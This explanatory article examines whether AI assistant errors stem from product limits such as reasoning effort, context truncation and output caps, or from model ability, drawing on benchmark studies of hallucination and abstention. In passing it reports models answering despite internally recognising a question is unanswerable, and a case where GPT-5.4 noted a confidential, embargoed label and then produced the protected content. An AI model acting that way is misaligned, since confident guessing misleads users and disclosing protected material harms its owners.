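# Product limits and model ability as causes of AI assistant errors: reasoning effort, context and conversation length

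## The model, the product around it, and the limits a product sets

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a language model with a product built around it. The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training fixes before the public uses them. A computer uses the weights and the text so far to calculate how likely each possible next piece of text, or token, is. It then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Anthropic, which makes Claude, roughly estimates in *Pricing* that one token is about four characters, or three-quarters of an English word. The product layer is everything between the weights and the user: default settings, standing instructions, rules about memory, limits, and the choice of which model answers.

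When an assistant gets something wrong, the cause can be the model or the product around it. The model may never have learned the fact or skill, or the product may have cut its reasoning short or deleted the part of the conversation that contained the answer. The user sees the same wrong answer either way, but the first kind of error calls for a better model and the second for a different product setting.

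### The path of one message

For example, a tenant might paste a lease into an assistant, ask about thirty questions over the next hour, and then ask whether they can sublet the spare room in March. That last question and the assistant's reply make up one turn.

The model receives more than the user's message. A program called the harness assembles the text that the model will read, runs the model, and passes on its answers and its tool calls (requests to search the web or do a calculation, for example). The assembled text begins with the system prompt, which contains the product's standing instructions on matters like tone, length and tools. Most users never see it. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its programming assistant, describes a hidden system prompt of 4,200 tokens (about 3,000 words), followed by notes from earlier sessions and details of the user's computer, all loaded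 before the user types anything.

The harness then adds the conversation so far. The weights do not change during a chat, as Lin (2026) stresses in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, so the model can see the lease only if the harness sends it again. The instructions, documents, tool descriptions, conversation history and new reply must all fit in the context window, the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account at once. Anthropic's developer page *Context windows* gives a window of one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, for the company's newest models.

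If a conversation outgrows the space the product allows, part of it has to be deleted or condensed. Truncation deletes the oldest part, which for the tenant is the lease. Chat apps, including Anthropic's own, can work this way. Compaction replaces the older part with a condensed version, which may reduce the lease to two sentences and may leave out the clause on subletting. If the harness uses retained reasoning, it also keeps the model's earlier thinking in the history on later turns. Otherwise, the model sees its past answers without the reasoning that led to them.

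A person or program must also choose which model answers and how hard it thinks. Some products use a router, a component that picks the model or the amount of reasoning for each request. Reasoning effort is a setting that guides how much a model thinks before it answers. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, lists levels from "none" to "max" in its guide to reasoning models, with "medium" as the default on many models. A thinking budget is a cruder control that caps the number of reasoning tokens a model may write. Developers can also raise or lower the effort during a conversation, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, so the tenant's thirtieth question may get less thought than the third.

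Next, the model writes its reasoning, which OpenAI says can take anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, depending on the problem. It then writes the answer, unless it reaches a cap on output first. OpenAI's cap covers reasoning and answer together, so a model can use all its tokens on reasoning before it produces any visible text. The developer then receives a response marked "incomplete" and still pays for the reasoning. OpenAI recommends that developers new to these models reserve at least 25,000 tokens for the reasoning and answer combined.

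The assistant may answer the tenant correctly. It may also abstain, either by declining to answer or by admitting that it can no longer see the lease. Or it may make a confident error, which is a wrong answer without any sign of doubt. If the reply cites a clause that the lease never contained, it is a hallucination, a statement presented as fact that neither the model's knowledge nor the material in its context supports.

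Here, "guardrail" means only a product limit, which is a restriction that the product layer sets on reasoning, context, turns or answer length. This usage has some precedent. Ng and Ng, a father and son who write a column for the Hong Kong newspaper *The Standard*, count memory settings and commercial choices among a product's guardrails, alongside its safety rules. More often, the word refers to filters that block harmful requests. Anthropic's strongest generally available model has such filters, which send many flagged questions about cybersecurity and biology to less capable models, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. These filters exist to prevent misuse, whereas a product limit applies just as much to harmless questions, such as one about a spare room.

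### Why companies set limits

Cost is the easiest reason to quantify. OpenAI's *Flagship models*, a price list for developers, gives the price of GPT-6.2 Astra as $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and OpenAI bills reasoning as output. Anthropic charges the same rates for Claude Fable 5.2. For example, a question and its instructions might come to 1,000 tokens, and the answer to 400 tokens, or about 300 words. The model might reason for 300 tokens or for 20,000, both within the range that OpenAI gives.

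| | Little reasoning | Much reasoning |
|---|---:|---:|
| Input (1,000 tokens) | $0.008 | $0.008 |
| Reasoning (300 or 20,000 tokens) | $0.012 | $0.800 |
| Answer (400 tokens) | $0.016 | $0.016 |
| Total | $0.036 | $0.824 |

The second answer costs 23 times as much as the first, though the two may be identical. At a million such questions a day, the difference is $788,000 a day. These are list prices, and OpenAI's own computing costs are presumably lower. But a company that buys at these rates and charges its users a flat monthly fee has to absorb the difference.

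Long histories cost money too, because the harness resends the conversation with every turn. At Astra's rates, 100,000 tokens of history add 80 cents to each new question, or 4 cents if OpenAI has recently processed the same text and can reuse the work.

Users also have to wait, looking at an empty screen, while a model writes its reasoning one token at a time. Price lists show how much speed is worth to customers. Anthropic charges double for a mode that runs Fable 5.2 up to 2.5 times faster, and OpenAI takes 40% off eligible background requests when the customer accepts an eight-hour window for the result. For GPT-6.1 Terra, one of its mid-priced models, OpenAI advises starting at medium effort and going higher only if the gain in quality justifies the extra time and tokens.

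Providers also have limited capacity, so they ration it. To "ensure fair and reliable access", OpenAI caps how many requests and tokens a customer may use per minute, according to its *GPT-6 Astra*. Thinking counts toward Anthropic's quotas, so an app that lets the model think longer can serve fewer people on the same quota.

The remaining reason is that answers may get worse in long chats. Anthropic warns developers that accuracy and recall fall as the text in the window grows, an effect known as context rot, and its *Compaction overview* gives declining response quality as one reason to condense old turns. Anthropic's *Context editing* adds that irrelevant material weakens the model's focus. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, warns that one misleading message can lead to odd or harmful behaviour many turns later. So a company may trim a conversation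 to improve the answers, but a rule that simply drops the oldest text will do so whether that text is clutter or the lease.

### What a model can do and what it does

"How good is this model?" has at least two answers, because the weights may achieve more under favourable settings than under the settings a particular user gets. Published scores tend to reflect favourable settings. Anthropic's comparison table for Fable 5.2 shows every model at its highest available effort unless a note gives another level, whereas OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra run at medium effort unless a developer changes the setting. Someone who picks a model from a table of maximum-effort scores and then uses it at a medium default is using a setting the table didn't measure.

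The system around a model can make a large difference to the results. Lin cites a test of GPT-4, now an old model, on FreshQA, a set of questions about current facts. GPT-4 was 32.6% to 49.0% more accurate with search results in the prompt than without them. In a 2024 trial that Lin also describes, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored only 2 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors with conventional resources, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors with conventional resources, so most of its advantage was lost in how the doctors and the model worked together. Lin writes that giving a model tools changes the system but not the predictor, and the same description fits these cases.

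### DeepSeek and the same-weights test

The best-known example of this split is less clear-cut than it is usually presented. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 with open weights, which anyone could download and run without DeepSeek's app. Many users noticed that R1 refused to criticise China's ruling party. According to CSET, those refusals came from a filtering layer around the model and disappeared when people ran the raw weights independently. If that explanation were complete, this would be a clear case of a product cause.

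Part of this is true. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested R1 on 646 politically sensitive topics through DeepSeek's API, the interface that developers' programs use. In some cases the service returned the error message "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer, which suggests a filter outside the model. Lin likewise describes filters on the official app's servers that interrupt or overwrite replies about the 1989 Tiananmen protests or the status of Taiwan.

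But the weights themselves were also censored. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) reports censorship in the version of R1 that DeepSeek distributes for local use, and presents about 10,030 English prompts that trigger it. The set includes only prompts that R1 censored and that none of three other models flagged as harmful, so it shows how wide the censorship is but not how often R1 censors political questions in general. Only 2.7% of the censored replies were open refusals. The others were stock statements favourable to China, with the reasoning left blank, and a tester who looked only for refusals would have counted them as answers.

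Later work on R1's weights supports Naseh and colleagues. Lin reports that independent groups retrained or edited the downloaded model until it answered political questions it had previously censored. If the censorship had been only in DeepSeek's app, the downloaded model would not have needed these changes.

Comparisons between different companies' models help less, because both the weights and the product change from one company to the next, and the comparison can't separate their effects. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, found that DeepSeek refused about 36% of 145 political questions in Chinese, while OpenAI's GPT-4o refused none. NIST, the US standards agency, found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did. In one of the agency's datasets,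 according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, the share that DeepSeek's V3.1 repeated was 5% in English and 12% in Chinese. Pan and Xu give a reason to expect censorship in both the weights and the product, since Chinese rules from 2023 require companies to prevent illegal content through both screening and retraining.

The result of a censorship test can also depend on the language used. NIST found that another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English. Asking a downloaded model a few questions in English therefore gives only weak evidence that censorship wasn't trained into its weights.

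CSET's account attributes too much to the product. R1's app had a filter that the downloaded weights lacked, but the weights also had tendencies that no change of app would remove. For wrong answers, as for refusals, a tester can separate the product's effects from the model's by keeping the weights fixed, changing one setting and asking the same questions again. If the number of errors changes, the setting caused the change. Engineers call a test that removes or changes only one component an ablation.

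This test can mislead because products usually pick each token with some randomness, so the same question can get different answers even when nothing has changed. A single before-and-after pair of screenshots is therefore weak evidence, and Pan and Xu put every question to each model in 100 separate conversations for a similar reason. The test also requires the same weights in both runs. When Anthropic's filters pass a biology question from Fable 5.2 to an older model, the reply comes from different weights, so a worse answer is no evidence about effort or context. The test is less conclusive when an error persists after one setting is changed, because another setting may be causing it.

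Anyone can download R1's weights and repeat the comparison. Most leading assistants run on private weights, so outsiders cannot tell, as Lin observes, which behaviour comes from the model and which from filtering. The nearest substitute is a snapshot, a named version that OpenAI lets developers lock in to keep behaviour consistent, though they have to trust OpenAI that nothing in it has changed.

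## How a limit turns into a confident error

A model makes a confident error when it fails to find the right answer but answers confidently anyway. Product limits mostly affect whether it finds the answer, while its training largely determines how it responds when it doesn't. If a company halves the reasoning that a model may do, for example, the model will probably fail on more questions, but it could still admit every failure.

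The two steps multiply:

share of confident errors = share of questions not solved × share of those answered anyway

Suppose an assistant gets 1,000 questions, fails to solve 200 and answers half of those anyway, making 100 confident errors. A tighter limit then raises the number of unsolved questions to 350. If the assistant still answers half of them, it makes 175 confident errors. If it also guesses more often and answers 80% of them, it makes 280. Of the 180 added errors, 75 come from solving fewer questions and 105 from guessing more often.

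Real models differ widely on both steps. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested several models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The middle column below shows each model's number of errors divided by its number of unsolved questions.

| Model | Not solved | Answered anyway | Errors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
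| Gemini 3 Pro | 29% | 97% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 63% | 48% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 51% | 86% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 51% | 92% | 47% |
| o4-mini | 79% | 97% | 77% |
| GPT-5-mini | 84% | 25% | 21% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 78% | 98% | 77% |

Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 made almost the same share of errors by opposite routes: Gemini knew far more and hardly ever abstained, while Opus knew less and abstained on about half of what it missed. (The graders sorted replies only into correct, incorrect and no answer, so a few of these errors may have carried a mild hedge.)

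The last two rows compare the same model, with the same weights, under different prompts. When Kalai and colleagues added an instruction to GPT-5-mini's questions telling it to make its best guess if unsure, its errors rose from 21% to 77%, while its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%. So training sets how readily a model guesses by default, but a sentence in the prompt can override that, and the system prompt is part of the product layer. An instruction to be brief might have a similar effect if it makes the model leave out caveats.

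### Why training produces guesses

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), by three researchers at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech, is the best-known account of that default. It begins with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, and shows that this stage produces errors even if every sentence in the training text is true.

Their argument compares writing with judging. Take a pile of statements, half of them valid and half random errors, and use the model to sort them: a statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain cutoff. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model that sorts badly must also write badly:

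rate of errors in writing ≥ 2 × rate of errors in sorting − (valid responses ÷ possible errors) − δ

δ measures how far the model's probabilities are from matching the training text at the cutoff, and ordinary pretraining tends to make it small. The ratio is also small when there are many ways to be wrong, as with a birthday, which has one right date and 364 wrong ones. If the training text never gave a person's birthday, the model can only guess whether a claim about it is true, and it gets half of these claims wrong. Doubling that error rate gives one, so almost every such birthday it writes will be false.

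The share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text is a good estimate of how much is missing from it. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, for example, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

More reasoning cannot supply a birthday that the model was never given, but it can fix other errors. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly answered 1. The two models have different weights, so this is only an illustration, but it suggests that a cap on reasoning risks errors on questions the model has to work out rather than recall.

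None of this makes false answers inevitable in a finished product. Kalai and colleagues point out that a database of answers with a calculator attached could reply "I don't know" to everything else and never hallucinate. Later training could teach a language model to abstain in the same way, but they argue that it often doesn't because of how benchmarks are scored. Of the ten popular benchmarks they checked, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at best. When a test gives no credit for abstaining, a wrong answer scores no lower than a blank, so a model that always guesses will outscore an equally knowledgeable one that says "I don't know" when it is unsure. Developers who use these scores to choose between versions will tend to choose the one that guesses.

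### When answering pays

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a penalty in the question itself. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1−t) points, where t is the confidence that the examiner wants the model to have before it answers. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The model gains by answering only if p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t) is above zero. Multiplying by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p − t. So the model should answer when p is greater than t and otherwise abstain.

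With t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. A model that is 80% sure can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. At 60% it can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 and should abstain, and at exactly 75% the two choices are equal. (The 2025 preprint misprints this penalty as 2, which would put the break-even point at two-thirds.)

Ordinary scoring is the case t = 0, where any chance of being right justifies an answer. Suppose a cap on reasoning lowers a model's chance of answering a question correctly from 90% to 40%. Under the 3-point penalty, the model should answer at 90% but abstain at 40%. Under ordinary scoring it should answer in both cases, so training towards ordinary scores never rewards a model for becoming more cautious when it is less likely to be right.

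Telling current models the penalty for a wrong answer helps only partly. In the 2026 experiment, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 generally abstained more as the stated threshold rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero, which Kalai and colleagues note is worse than always abstaining. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) applies the idea during training by stating in the prompt how much an abstention is worth.

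### Reasoning training and abstention

In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found that teaching two models to reason made them worse at spotting questions they couldn't answer. The benchmark combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. One asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without giving the dog's weight. The researchers counted any clear expression of doubt as an abstention. They used another language model to judge the responses, and its judgments matched human labels 88% of the time.

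Two reasoning models abstained less often than the models they were made from. On questions that called for abstention, Llama 3.3 70B abstained 66% of the time, compared with 46% for the version DeepSeek trained to reason. Qwen2.5 32B abstained 71% of the time, compared with 43% for its reasoning version, s1.1. The reasoning versions were more accurate on answerable questions, by three and five points respectively. But they often invented the missing information, and sometimes gave a definite answer after expressing doubt in their reasoning.

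This drop of 24 points does not extend to all reasoning models, and how a model is trained seems to matter more than whether it reasons. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from the same period, abstained on 66%, close to GPT-4o's 69%. In the Tülu 3 models, the training stage that rewards verifiably correct answers lowered abstention by only one or two points. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that a different reward raises abstention.

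Newer models also vary widely in how often they abstain. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight models on Arctic science. When the right answer was among the options, abstention rates ranged from 0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63% for ChatGPT Astra, both OpenAI models. Replacing the right answer with a wrong one raised abstention by only about 5 percentage points on average. The increase was statistically significant for just two models, Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, at about 11 points each. So a model that abstains often may be cautious about everything and only slightly able to tell when the right answer is missing.

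The more useful tests of product limits keep the model's weights fixed and change the amount of reasoning. Kirichenko and colleagues interrupted s1.1's reasoning at five points between 512 and 4,096 tokens. With less reasoning, its accuracy fell, but it abstained on unanswerable questions at least as often. For o1, they found no steady pattern across effort levels. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), which tested whether models reject robot instructions they should not carry out, found that GPT-5.4 abstained less at higher reasoning levels. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026), the testers asked GPT-5.4 mini to fix bugs that did not exist. It correctly left the code alone in 61.5% of cases at low effort and 65.8% at extra-high effort, well within the margin of error. Changing the wording of the task made a larger difference.

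There is little evidence that lower effort would cause the rise from 175 errors to 280 in the invented example, because these models did not become clearly more willing to guess when they reasoned less. But this evidence is indirect, since the questions had no right answer at any setting. A limit causes errors on questions that the model could have solved with a higher limit, and the model may find those harder to recognise.

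### Can a model notice that it has been limited?

Whether a model can notice that a limit has removed something depends on the clues that remain. When truncation deletes a tenant's lease, later questions may still mention "the lease", and a careful model could work out that a document is missing. Compaction leaves fewer clues, because a two-sentence summary of a lease can look complete. Low effort may leave none, since the model has no record of the reasoning it would have done at a higher setting. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) tested a related ability and found that GPT-5 overestimated how long tasks would take it by an average factor of 10.6 at low effort and 4.9 at high effort. The error shrank at high effort only because the work took longer, and GPT-5 could not predict how much it would reason.

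A hard cap is the easiest limit to detect, but the harness detects it, not the model. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) tested caps on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With a cap of 128 tokens, nearly all the replies that hit the cap contained no answer, so a user would see that something had gone wrong. With a cap of 512 tokens, the testers could recover answers from some of the unfinished work, and 31.8% of the interrupted problems had correct answers, compared with 99.0% of those the model finished. Harder problems take longer, so the cap can't explain the whole gap. But if a product forces an answer out of unfinished reasoning, the user may see a plausible wrong number instead of an obvious failure.

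Few studies have directly measured confidence under limits, and their results agree on little. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) varied the thinking budget of Gemini 2.5 Flash while the model judged how confident experts were in statements about climate science. The model overstated the experts' confidence less with no thinking (by 6%) than with 384 tokens of thinking (by 21.3%), but judging experts' confidence isn't the same as judging one's own answer. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) proposes a theory in which some reasoning improves calibration and too much harms it. Its experiments can't settle the question because they use small or old Llama models, the results vary a lot between runs, and the larger model ran only without reasoning. In those experiments, the smaller model gave some wrong answers with at least 90% confidence when it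 ran without reasoning.

There is even less evidence on missing history. The closest substitute is a test in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026), which removed the scientific data that questions depended on. Claude Opus 5.5 still chose the answer in the key in 85% of runs. When the test added the option "The provided data are insufficient to determine the answer", that figure fell to 37%. Opus never chose that option when the data were present, so it could often tell when they were missing, but it didn't act on this until the format gave it a way to. The answers that matched the key were correct, but without the data they had no visible support, and a user in a real conversation would have no key to check them against.

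Other work finds that models can recognize a problem and carry on anyway. According to *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025), reasoning models can internally recognize that a problem is unsolvable but still fail to abstain. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes the same behavior in models that use tools. In one case, GPT-5.4 read out a label marking a document as confidential and embargoed, then produced the protected content.

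### Would a well-calibrated model make limits harmless?

If a model always knew when it was likely to be wrong, a limit would seem only to make it say "I don't know" more often. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, says that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain. In the two-step formula, if the share answered anyway is zero, there are no confident errors, however tight the limit.

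"Calibrated" has two meanings in this debate. Kalai and Vempala showed in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) that a pretrained model whose probabilities match its training text should produce falsehoods even under ideal conditions. The objection uses the word for a finished assistant whose confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, 80% of the answers it is 80% confident in are right.

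Some evidence supports the objection. *HalluWorld* (2026) tests models on small simulated worlds whose true state the testers know. On its probes of uncertainty, GPT-5.5 hallucinated in 0.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 1.1%, both with reasoning switched off. But on causal questions about the same worlds, the rates were 24.5% and 19.7%, so a low rate on one kind of question did not carry over to another.

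Even a perfectly calibrated model can make more confident errors under a tighter limit. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model answers whenever it is more than 75% confident. With a generous setting, it is 99% confident on each of 500 questions and gets 5 wrong. A tighter limit lowers its confidence to 80%, which is still above the threshold, so it answers them all and gets 100 wrong. The added errors are confident errors unless the assistant also tells the user that each answer has a 20% chance of being wrong.

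Even a well-calibrated model can be confidently wrong when a product limit leaves it with inaccurate information. If it can see only a summary of a lease, and the summary wrongly includes the landlord's permission to sublet, the model can be reasonably confident that subletting is allowed and still mislead the tenant.

Answering "I don't know" can also do harm when a better setting would have produced the answer. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) compared models working alone with the same models in a chain of several agents, on questions that combine text and images. Claude Sonnet 4.5 handled 90.7% of unanswerable questions correctly in the chain, up from 52.8% when working alone, but its accuracy on answerable ones fell from 66.2% to 46.2%. GPT-5 showed a smaller tradeoff, gaining about 18 points on unanswerable questions and losing 6 on answerable ones.

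## Reasoning effort: how it is set and what less of it does to problem solving

A reasoning model works through a problem in writing. It splits the question into parts, tries an approach, checks the result and sometimes starts again. When a product limits reasoning tokens, the model has fewer to use for checks and second attempts. To control how much a model reasons, a company can set a named effort level, impose a hard ceiling or let the model decide, and Anthropic's current models combine all three.

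### Levels, ceilings and adaptive thinking

A named level such as "low" or "high" works much like an instruction. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, the company inserts the chosen level into the prompt and has trained the model to reason more or less in response. No program counts tokens to enforce the level. Anthropic's *Effort* calls the setting "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget", and Google's *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* likewise describes Gemini's levels as relative guidelines.

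On Claude models, the effort level affects everything the model writes, including its tool calls. Anthropic warns that when Claude Haiku 5.5, its model for high-volume work, runs at low effort with a long agent prompt, it is more likely to skip a search or a check, or to stop early. Low effort can therefore leave a model with less information as well as less reasoning. If the tenant asks whether local law lets a landlord refuse a subtenant, a model on low effort may answer from memory when at higher effort it would have looked up the law.

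A program enforces a hard ceiling by counting tokens and stopping the model when it reaches the limit. Anthropic's ceiling, like OpenAI's, covers the reasoning and the answer together. When Claude reaches it, the text ends, and the developer receives a code that gives the token limit as the reason. The app can then show the fragment, report an error or try again. Anthropic warns that Claude is more likely to reach the ceiling at high effort and above, so a developer who raises the effort to get better answers without also raising the ceiling may get more unfinished ones.

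A limit can also apply to the reasoning alone. The harness then ends the reasoning at the limit and makes the model answer from the reasoning it has done so far, as Kirichenko and colleagues did when they interrupted s1.1. Google's older Gemini 2.5 models accept a reasoning budget, of up to 32,768 tokens on the Pro version, but Google's *Thinking* describes it as a soft limit, so the model may use more or fewer tokens.

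With adaptive thinking, the model determines how much to reason about each request. It might answer a simple factual question without any reasoning but reason at length about a difficult bug. No effort level guarantees that Claude will think about every request. Anthropic says that thinking per request also tends to decrease as a conversation grows longer, even if the settings stay the same.

Prompt wording can also affect how much the model thinks. For developers who want less thinking, Anthropic suggests standing instructions that end "When in doubt, respond directly." A user can encourage more thinking by adding "Please think hard before responding" to a message. Anthropic cautions that the effect of such prompts can depend on their exact wording and advises developers to measure it.

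The weak point of adaptive thinking is that the model has to judge how hard a question is before working on it. *Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need* (Iacobacci, Qian and colleagues, 2025) reports that Su and colleagues (2025) found that models often misjudge difficulty and don't lengthen their responses enough when a problem is hard. Confident errors are therefore likely on questions that look easy but aren't. The subletting question might be an example, if page two of the lease allows subletting and an amendment on page nine withdraws the permission.

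### Levels and defaults in current products

A request that doesn't name a level gets the model's default. The table gives the settings that the three companies document for developers.

| Model | Levels | Default |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.1 Sol | low and above | medium |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | high |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | high |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | medium |
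| Claude Haiku 5.5 | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | medium |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | low, medium, high | high |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | low, medium, high | medium |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | minimal, low, medium, high | minimal |

"Xhigh" is short for "extra high". Developers can no longer switch reasoning off in some of the stronger models. OpenAI rejects requests that set GPT-6.2 Astra's reasoning effort to "none", and Google doesn't let developers disable thinking on Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI also sells a separate "pro" mode, which puts more model work into each answer at whatever effort level the developer chooses.

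An app can override the developer default. Anthropic's programming assistant started Opus 4.7 at xhigh effort, according to Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code*, while developers who called the model directly got high effort by default. Two people could therefore disagree about how good Opus 4.7 was because one was getting more reasoning by default.

The default effort also changes between model versions, so people can easily mistake a change in settings for a change in the model's ability. OpenAI's reasoning models before GPT-5.1 defaulted to medium effort, but GPT-5.1 defaults to "none", according to Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type*. A developer who replaced GPT-5 with GPT-5.1 without setting the effort would have switched reasoning off. If the app then failed at arithmetic, its users would probably conclude that the new model was worse. The default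 also dropped from high in Opus 5 to medium in Opus 5.5, so a request that doesn't set the effort gets a lower level after the upgrade.

The same level name can mean different things in different models. Anthropic says it calibrated the levels of Sonnet 5.5 differently from those of Sonnet 5, and it advises developers to test the levels again rather than carry over an old setting. There is even less reason to expect "medium" at OpenAI to match "medium" at Google.

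### The setting requested and the setting delivered

Sometimes the requested setting never reaches the model. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, sent 12,350 requests to seven models through OpenRouter, a gateway that gives developers one interface to many companies' models. The requests to reasoning models asked for thinking ceilings of 0, 1,024, 4,096 or 8,192 tokens. Kraishan then recorded how many reasoning tokens each model had really used, and the averages were far from the requests:

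| Ceiling requested | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 (thinking version) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,188 | 1,074 |
| 1,024 | 437 | 116 | 1,555 | 1,321 |
| 4,096 | 575 | 118 | 1,605 | 1,440 |
| 8,192 | 620 | 118 | 1,617 | 1,436 |

Only Claude stayed within its reasoning token limits, and it used far fewer tokens than the higher limits allowed, so doubling the limit from 4,096 to 8,192 added only 45 tokens on average. OpenAI's models accept only effort levels, so the gateway converted each limit into a level, and all three limits produced nearly the same amount of reasoning. Nothing enforced the limit for DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. At the 1,024 setting, 79% of R1's calls and 52% of Qwen3's exceeded it, and both models still reasoned when asked not to.

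Vercel, which runs another gateway, documents a similar conversion. Its shared effort setting passes "low" to Gemini 3 models unchanged but converts the other levels to high. A developer who asks for medium through this setting gets high and presumably pays more.

These conversions can invalidate a same-weights test. In Kraishan's setup, GPT-5.1 does almost the same amount of reasoning with a ceiling of 1,024 tokens as with one of 8,192, so finding the same errors in both runs wouldn't show that they come from the weights. Developers can check whether the setting changed anything, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all report the number of reasoning tokens to them, but people using a chat app usually can't.

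### What less effort does to scores

The clearest results come from puzzles that take several steps to solve. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles in which a model sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies the rule to a new grid. ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind it, often tests the same model at several reasoning levels, without web search or other tools. The scores reported for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 are:

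| Effort | Solved | Not solved | Gain over the level below |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Low | 33.0% | 67.0% | |
| Medium | 70.4% | 29.6% | 37.4 points |
| High | 83.3% | 16.7% | 12.9 points |
| Xhigh | 85.0% | 15.0% | 1.7 points |

The weights are the same in every row, yet GPT-5.5 failed more than four times as many puzzles at low effort as at xhigh. Someone who saw only the low-effort results could easily conclude that the model was bad at abstract reasoning. The test requires a grid as the answer, so it measures only the first step of the two-step formula, the share of questions not solved. It does not show whether GPT-5.5 would have admitted that it couldn't solve a puzzle if the format had allowed that.

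The last gain, 1.7 points, is too small to rely on. It amounts to about two of the evaluation set's 120 tasks, and ARC Prize takes each score from a single run. High settings can also lose points for causes other than poor reasoning, since ARC Prize sees more timeouts at higher levels and marks a task wrong when a model doesn't produce a full set of outputs. At xhigh, GPT-5.5 cost $1.87 per task.

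Scores also vary widely with effort for a newer model, GPT-6 Astra. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games, it scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at max with a minimal harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. However, it scored 35.2% at "none", higher than at low effort.

### Diminishing returns and the hard tasks behind an average

ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* reports that scores usually level off as thinking time grows. Anthropic advises customers to expect the same from Fable 5.2, with most of the gain reached by high effort and often only a small gain from xhigh to max.

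The likely reason is that problems differ in how much reasoning they need. A test might have 100 problems, of which 60 need up to 500 tokens of reasoning, 25 need 2,000, 10 need 10,000, and 5 are beyond the model at any length. With a limit of 500 tokens, the model would score 60. Raising the limit to 2,000 would add 25 points, and raising it to 10,000 would add only 10 more. Any further increase would add nothing, because the model can't solve the remaining 5 problems.

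Average accuracy can make low effort look safer than it is. Suppose 95% of an assistant's questions are easy, and it gets 98% of them right at any setting. It gets 80% of the hard questions right at high effort and 20% at low effort. Overall accuracy is then 97.1% at high effort and 94.1% at low effort. A company might reasonably accept a loss of three points in return for a much smaller bill. But at low effort, users who ask a hard question get a wrong answer four times out of five instead of once, and they can't tell from the screen which kind of question they asked.

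Iacobacci and colleagues report results for three small open-weight models on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Their thinking budget was a minimum, not a maximum. Whenever a model tried to stop before reaching it, the testers inserted the word "Wait" to make it continue. The table gives the number of problems solved.

| Minimum thinking tokens | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-8B |
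|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 (thinking off) | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| 2,000 | 14 | 10 | 10 |
| 4,000 | 14 | 14 | 12 |
| 6,000 | 19 | 13 | 12 |
| 8,000 | 17 | 15 | 14 |
| 10,000 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 12,000 | 20 | 17 | 14 |
| 20,000 | 22 | 18 | 14 |
| 24,000 | 20 | 18 | 12 |

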